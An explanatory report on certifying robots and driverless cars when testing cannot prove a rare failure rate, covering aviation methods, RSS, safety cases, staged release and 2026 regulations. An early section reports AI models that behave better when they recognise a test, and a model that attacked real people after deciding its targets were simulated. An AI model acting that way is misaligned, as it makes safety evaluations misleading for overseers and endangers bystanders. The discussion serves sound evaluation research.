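Every bound in this example assumes that the robot behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption can fail even if the robot's learned model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because performance can drop when objects differ from those in training. A spill-cleaning robot tested by Snyder and colleagues succeeded in 80% of trials with a towel and mug like those in its training, but in only 28% with a differently patterned towel and a taller mug. A laboratory that tests robots only with familiar objects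 will overestimate how well they work where objects are unfamiliar.

A model that does recognize a test could also behave better because of it. Here again, the evidence comes from language models, not robots. A monitor, often another AI model, can look for signs of this in a model's actions and written reasoning. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

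The AI company Anthropic has looked for such an effect in audits of its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge examined signs of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state in audit transcripts. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

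The possible effect on a test record is easy to calculate. Suppose a robot recognizes a share s of its test hours and never causes harm during them. Only the other hours count as evidence about ordinary use, so after n hours without an injury the upper bound is

r ≈ 3/((1 − s)n)

If s were 90%, 30 million clean hours would count as only 3 million, and the bound would be ten times higher. If the robot recognized every test, the record would place no limit on its behavior in use. This is the worst case, and the language-model evidence does not show that a robot would behave this way, but a tester would need some reason to rule it out. Obvious flaws in a simulated scene, such as objects that appear from nowhere, could make a test easy to recognize.

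A system can also be dangerous if it mistakes a real situation for a test. A robot in a kitchen, for example, could injure someone it took for part of a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

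Test recognition isn't a problem in ordinary service, because the robot is already in use. A developer could compare service records with test results. For common behavior, such as how closely the robot passes people, a few hundred observations might be enough to find a difference. But if a robot did something harmful once in 100,000 attempts in homes and never in tests, the developer would need about 300,000 such attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

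## Certification when testing cannot prove the rate

Regulators have approved airliners for decades without anyone testing the flight software for a billion hours. They rely on analysis of the design, control over the development process, and reports from aircraft in service. Authorities that approve cars or robots can use the same kinds of evidence, along with mathematical proof, structured argument and gradual release. Each of these usually supports a narrower claim about safety than an upper limit on the failure rate.

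### How aviation reaches one in a billion

The FAA tolerates a catastrophic failure condition about once per billion flight hours. Engineers show mainly by calculation that a design meets this limit. In a fault tree, they work backward from the catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They then estimate each component's failure rate from tests and service records and combine the rates.

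Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two control channels fail in the same hour, and each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once per 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating each channel's rate takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Directly testing the aircraft against a limit of one crash per billion hours would take 3 billion hours, 10,000 times as long.

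This reduction in testing depends on the two channels failing independently. If one channel failure in a hundred also disables the other channel, the aircraft crashes once per 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the allowed rate. To stay within the limit, no more than about one channel failure in 10,000 can disable both. Safety analysts look for anything that could do so, such as a fire or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both channels, and designers keep the channels' wiring and power supplies apart. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure causes a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

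DO-178C, a guidance document that American and European aviation authorities accept, sorts software into five levels by the worst failure it could contribute to. At level A, for catastrophic failures, developers must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and independent reviewers check much of the work. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "open the spoilers if the wheels are spinning and the aircraft is on the ground", this takes three tests.

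DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its software levels, and safety analysts can't enter a level in the fault tree as a failure rate. The one-in-a-billion calculation therefore covers random hardware failures, while the authorities accept disciplined development as evidence about the software. This approach is consistent with Butler and Finelli, who showed that nobody could measure such a rate before release, because the authorities don't ask for that measurement.

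The safety record of airliners supports that policy, but a disciplined process can't correct a wrong requirement. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. The software largely did what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds.

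Learned models create a more basic difficulty because reviewers have no precise requirement to trace. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly what the program should conclude from each image. Money and labor are also obstacles. Jackson and colleagues put the cost of NASA's flight software at over $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software. The mathematical proof of seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years.

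### A formal definition of careful driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed proving part of the driving software safe instead of measuring its failure rate. They estimate that human drivers cause one death per million hours, and argue that society will accept only a thousandth of that rate from machines. They calculate that demonstrating such a rate would take a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and that developers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. That distance is too short, because a car exactly at the limit would still have a 37% chance of causing no deaths over 30 billion miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles without a death. The researchers reject simulation as a substitute because a simulator that is accurate for one driving program may be wrong for the next.

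Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules of careful driving into mathematics. The simplest rule is to avoid hitting the car ahead. It requires a gap of at least

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes t seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The formula assumes the car ahead brakes no harder than B. The first three terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

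The proof doesn't require any test miles. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the car must start the prescribed response, and the formula guarantees enough room to complete it. The episode therefore ends without contact, either because the gap is safe again or because the car has stopped. The same reasoning applies to every later episode. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and blocked views.

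The RSS proof shows only that the car won't cause a collision, provided that its view of the road is correct and other road users stay within the assumed limits. A car with traffic on all sides, for example, still can't escape a driver who swerves into it. In most of the Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, so even perfect compliance with RSS might not have prevented them. RSS's rules also concern other road users, so they don't keep a car out of floodwater.

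The required gap also depends heavily on the assumed braking limit. The table is for two cars travelling at 108 kilometers per hour, with a response time of half a second, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s².

| Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 40 meters |
| 8 m/s² | 58 meters |
| 10 m/s² | 70 meters |
| Instant stop | 115 meters |

If the software assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10, the car behind could hit it at 38 kilometers per hour while following every rule. Assuming the car ahead could stop instantly would remove that risk but require a longer gap. Human drivers commonly leave less than 45 meters at this speed, so others would keep cutting in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. This is sensible because drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² far more often than they have fatal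 crashes, so traffic recordings can be used to measure how often it happens.

Perception remains. The proposal is to build three separate sensing systems, for example with cameras, radar and lidar, and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger at a rate of at most p, and raises a false alarm at a rate of at most p, the rate of dangerous errors by the majority is at most

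6cp²

The factor c measures how much more often two systems err together than they would if their errors were independent. For a limit of one dangerous error per billion hours, the formula gives:

| Value of c | Errors allowed in each system | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per 77,000 hours | 230,000 |
| 100 | 1 per 770,000 hours | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 per 2.4 million hours | 7.3 million |

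Even the last row is far below 3 billion hours. But, as with separately written programs, a developer can't confirm independence by testing. If c is 1, showing how rarely two systems err together would take 18 billion clean hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics instead. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. This is a good reason to expect a moderate c, but it hardly applies to errors that begin in the software, such as two learned models both failing to recognize an overturned truck.

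### Checking each action

An older way to use a component that nobody can fully verify is to supervise it with a simpler one. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. If this controller works, the safety argument depends much less on the main one.

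In cars, perception is harder to verify than control. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent crashes across normal driving conditions, but that a conventional monitor can't do all three. Suppose a monitor brakes when enough reflections detected by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, come from close ahead. A threshold of 10% would make the car stop for snowflakes on an empty road, while a threshold of 90% would make it miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve the problem, but it would be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues expect RSS to have the same weakness because it relies on the car's full perception system.

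One design requires the main software to provide evidence that each action is safe. To keep driving, the software selects lidar points showing that laser beams traveled unobstructed through the space ahead. A small monitor checks that the readings came from the sensor and are dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify even if the main software is a neural network. The sensors, brakes and steering still have to work, and evidence that the road is clear now doesn't rule out a child running into it.

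### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that a taxi is acceptably safe in one city, and break that claim into narrower ones about braking, perception, remote assistance and maintenance. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient.

Jackson and colleagues compare a safety case with the way engineers justify a skyscraper. The engineers can't test a thousand copies of the building, so they calculate how it will respond to the expected forces. Statistical testing has the advantage of not depending on the designers' reasoning, but it therefore makes no use of what they know about weak points. A safety case uses that knowledge, and its strength depends on whether experts find the argument convincing.

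UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, applies this approach to machines that work without human supervision. Koopman led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessment of that case, but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Developers also have to define measurements that will reveal when an assumption is wrong. For instance, if a case assumes that remote assistants recognize school buses, a wrong answer like the one in Austin is evidence against that assumption and requires a response.

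Waymo first published its release method in 2020, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. The method covers hazards from the hardware, the car's driving behavior and operations such as remote assistance. Before a release, reviewers examine hazard analyses, collision-avoidance tests, simulated driving and road results, and managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo has disclosed what kinds of evidence it uses, but mostly not how good the results must be.

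Nancy Leveson has objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. An official British review in 2009 described an extreme example, the safety case for the Nimrod surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case should have revealed the fire hazard, but the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had a long service history. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

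Defenders reply that authors should list the ways each claim could be false and let the claim stand only after they have dealt with each one. Independent assessors then look for objections the authors missed. This is a reasonable answer to careless work, but it depends on assessors who can refuse approval and know enough to find the gaps, and the most knowledgeable people often work for the developer.

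Doubt about the argument also limits how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose the claimed rate is one failure per billion hours, but an assessor sees a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true rate would be one per 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about one per 10 million hours, a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

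Moderate testing can reduce that part of the risk. A system with one failure per 100,000 hours has almost no chance of surviving a million hours without one. The assessor may not know how bad the rate would be if the argument were wrong, but very high rates would have shown up in the test and very low ones add little risk. The worst case lies in between, and for a small doubt d and T clean hours it adds at most about

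d/(2.7T)

to the expected rate. With d at 1% and T at a million hours, the total is at most about 4.7 failures per billion hours. With 10 million hours, it is about 1.4. The test alone could never support such a claim, and the argument alone would leave too much doubt. The result still assumes that the test matches later use and that the 1% is a fair estimate.

### What a staged release costs

Releasing a machine in stages makes public use part of the evidence, so the public is exposed to failures while that evidence is collected. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit r takes 3/r units of exposure without a failure. If the true rate is exactly r, people using or encountering the machine will face three failures on average over that much exposure.

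| True rate compared with the limit | Expected failures over 3/r | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| Equal | 3 | 5% |
| Three times | 9 | 0.01% |

For a machine whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, stopping the trial at the first failure reduces the expected number of failures from 3 to 0.95, since the trial ends with either one failure or none. But developers usually investigate a failure, make a repair and start again. If the repairs don't improve the rate and the count restarts each time, the machine will have an average of 19 failures before it completes a clean run. At the human death rate, that means 19 deaths over about 1.5 billion miles, followed by 275 million miles without a death, which doesn't prove that the machine's rate is below the limit.

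Checking repeatedly whether the results have become good enough also raises the chance of approving a machine that should fail. Suppose a regulator will accept no failures after testing of length 3.0/r, one after 4.74/r, two after 6.30/r or three after 7.75/r. Each rule alone gives a machine whose failure rate is exactly the limit, r, a 5% chance of passing. If meeting any one of the four is enough, the chance is about 11%, and with unlimited further checks the machine would eventually pass.

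The regulator can divide the 5% among the four checks, which raises the clean exposure needed at the first from 3.0/r to 4.4/r. A sequential rule is more efficient. It compares how likely the record would be at a tenth of the limit with how likely it would be at the limit. The machine passes when the first is at least 20 times the second. After k failures in n units, this means

(1/10)^k × exp(0.9rn) ≥ 20

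The regulator can apply this test after every mile, and a machine whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. A machine with no failures must drive 3.3/r miles to pass, 11% more than in the ordinary test, and each failure adds 2.6/r miles. If the limit is the human death rate, passing takes 305 million miles if there are no deaths and 235 million more for each death. A separate rule should stop the release if the results are bad. By a similar comparison, three deaths within the first 14 million miles would be strong evidence of a rate well above the human one. Regulators may want to stop sooner, especially if an investigation finds a fault that every car shares.

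Limiting the fleet's size reduces the harm that occurs before anyone can react. If an update causes one serious crash per 100,000 miles, and the developer needs two weeks to find and withdraw it, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will have 80 such crashes, while one driving 200,000 miles a week will have four.

The rule of three also shows how fast a fleet can reasonably grow. After n miles without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n per mile, so the next n miles could bring three failures. If the next stage is ten times as long as all the driving so far, it could bring 30. A regulator that wants to keep this worst case below one failure can let each stage add only about a third of the miles already driven.

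For cars, some of these failures replace harm that human drivers would have caused. Human drivers cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a driverless fleet with the same rate adds none overall, although different people may die. A fleet with twice that rate adds about three. The people near the first fleets bear that risk, while later users elsewhere benefit from the evidence. Most household robots replace work that rarely injures anyone seriously, such as loading a dishwasher, so nearly every serious injury they cause is additional.

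Kalra and Paddock propose pilot studies and rules that regulators revise. This approach suits cases where testing cannot prove the failure rate, but only if the regulator can actually tighten the rules. To do so, the regulator needs mileage and crash reports from every operator, automatic limits on fleet growth, and the power to withdraw cars that a company already depends on for income.

### What the law requires in late 2026

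The new international rules rely mostly on safety cases. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two texts. One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, which recognize each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into national law.

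The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on July 30 as draft Regulation 185. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

Both texts require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. But according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the template sets no numerical performance requirements. Under the draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the human standard, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same rule with different evidence. Regulators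 are already considering additions. The European Commission's proposals of October 2026 include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for market introduction. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The regulation doesn't require such a test, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is no greater than in comparable human-driven services.

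Its scenario requirements are much easier to check. The car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 kilometers per hour while the car is driving at up to 60. It must also avoid a vehicle that cuts in with more than a certain time to collision. For cars whose passengers wear seat belts, the published values fit the formula

time to collision = v/12 + 0.25 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The 12 comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the quarter second allows for the delay before full braking. If the car is traveling 60 kilometers per hour faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. An authority can test this on a track in an afternoon, though passing shows nothing about how often the car will misjudge a cut-in on the road.

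Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government will decide whether a vehicle meets this standard by applying a statement of safety principles, which is not yet final. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes a consultation on ten draft principles that closed on September 9, 2026.

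The UK's proposed safety principles for self-driving vehicles concern behavior such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the statement of these principles to go before Parliament in 2027. A pilot program that began in May 2026 is gathering evidence from real services, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

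The United States has no federal approval step for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can act afterward through investigations and recalls. Sidley notes that as of March 2026 there was no federal regulation specific to automated driving, though a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority. A company whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards needs an exemption, and AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) records that NHTSA has granted one to Zoox. NHTSA also plans new guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an October 2026 outline of it, which includes possible chapters on safety cases and driverless deployment.

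California requires a company to get one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars. The company describes its testing and certifies that it considers the vehicles safe for the stated operating conditions. The state doesn't require statistical proof of a crash rate, but it collects reports and can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise and with Waymo's freeway driving.

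| Jurisdiction | Evidence before release | Numerical limit on deaths or crashes |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Audited safety management, safety case, three kinds of testing | None |
| EU rules of 2022 | Safety documentation, scenario tests, checks by the authority | One death per 10 million hours, indicative only |
| Britain | Assessment against safety principles still in draft | None in the Act |
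| US federal rules | Manufacturer's own certification to vehicle standards | None for automated driving |
| California | Testing in stages, with a permit for each | None |

### Limits that a robot can't exceed

Robot safety standards mostly avoid the problem of rare failures by restricting what the machine can physically do. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, allows fences that keep people away, sensors that slow or stop the robot as someone approaches, or robots too weak and slow to cause serious injury on contact. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability and failure to stop.

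Engineers can check these limits without estimating how often the robot's learned model makes a mistake. They set the robot to its highest permitted speed and load, run it into a measuring device and record the force. If a separate controller enforces the speed limit, the result holds for any movement the model outputs. One worst-case test can therefore cover many situations that nobody has listed.

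The permitted speed follows from the physics of the collision. ISO/TS 15066, a specification whose contents the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed, treats the human body as a mass on a spring:

maximum speed = F/√(mk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the masses of the robot and the person as mass₁ × mass₂/(mass₁ + mass₂). For a brief impact on the chest, the specification allows 280 newtons and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 40 kilograms.

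| Effective moving mass of the robot and its load | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 40 kg | 0.40 m/s |

The calculation still uses a failure rate, but it is the safety controller's rate. Industrial robots commonly use safety functions that may fail dangerously up to once per million hours. Engineers calculate this figure from component data, as they do in aviation. In the earlier example, a robot pressed against someone once per 1,000 hours, and its force limiter was allowed to be out of order in at most one contact in 10,000. If technicians test the limiter once a month, a fault remains hidden for about 365 hours on average, so the limiter is out of order in 3.7 contacts per 10,000. Testing it weekly lowers this to 0.8, which meets the requirement.

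The usual response to danger is to cut a robot's power, but a robot that balances on legs or two wheels then falls over. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the floor releases about 530 joules as it falls, more than 300 times the energy of the permitted chest impact. Only part of that energy would reach a person nearby, but it could still seriously harm a small child. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, addresses industrial robots that actively keep their balance. For these machines, a safe stop depends on working motors and software, so engineers have to show that the robot can lower itself or fall in a controlled way, including after a fault.

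Force limits are also not enough once a robot does more useful work. Lifting a 70-kilogram person takes about 690 newtons, nearly five times the 140 newtons that the specification allows for sustained pressure on the chest. A knife is dangerous even at low force. If its edge touches skin over 2 square millimeters, 10 newtons produce a pressure of 500 newtons per square centimeter, about four times the limit for the breastbone. A robot carrying a pot of hot soup can also spill it on someone while its arm stays within the force limits.

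Some of these tasks allow other physical safeguards, such as a locking lid on the pot or an enclosure around the knife. Others require the robot to recognize the situation, for example to move quickly only when nobody is near. A simple sensor that stops the robot whenever anything moves is easy to verify, but in a family kitchen it would stop the robot almost constantly. A system that distinguishes a toddler from a swinging door is more useful, but it probably depends on a learned model, which raises the same difficulty that Jackson and colleagues describe for cars.

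An approving body could allow such tasks first in a few workplaces with trained staff, and accept that nobody knows the injury rate. A hundred robots working eight hours a day accumulate 292,000 hours a year. If they caused one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the limit in the earlier example, about three people would be seriously hurt in the first year. With 10,000 robots in homes, working the same hours with the same injury rate, about 290 people would be.
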